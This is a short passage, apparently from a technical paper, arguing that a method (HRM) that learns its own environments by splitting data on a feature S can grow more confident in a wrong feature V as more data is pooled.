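This speed can be harmful when the environments are learned. If S is right 90% of the time and HRM has split the data by S, each point gives 0.47 bits of evidence against S and none against V. Evidence for V, the wrong feature, therefore accumulates faster than evidence for S would with the true sources, and pooling more data only makes the method more certain of V.
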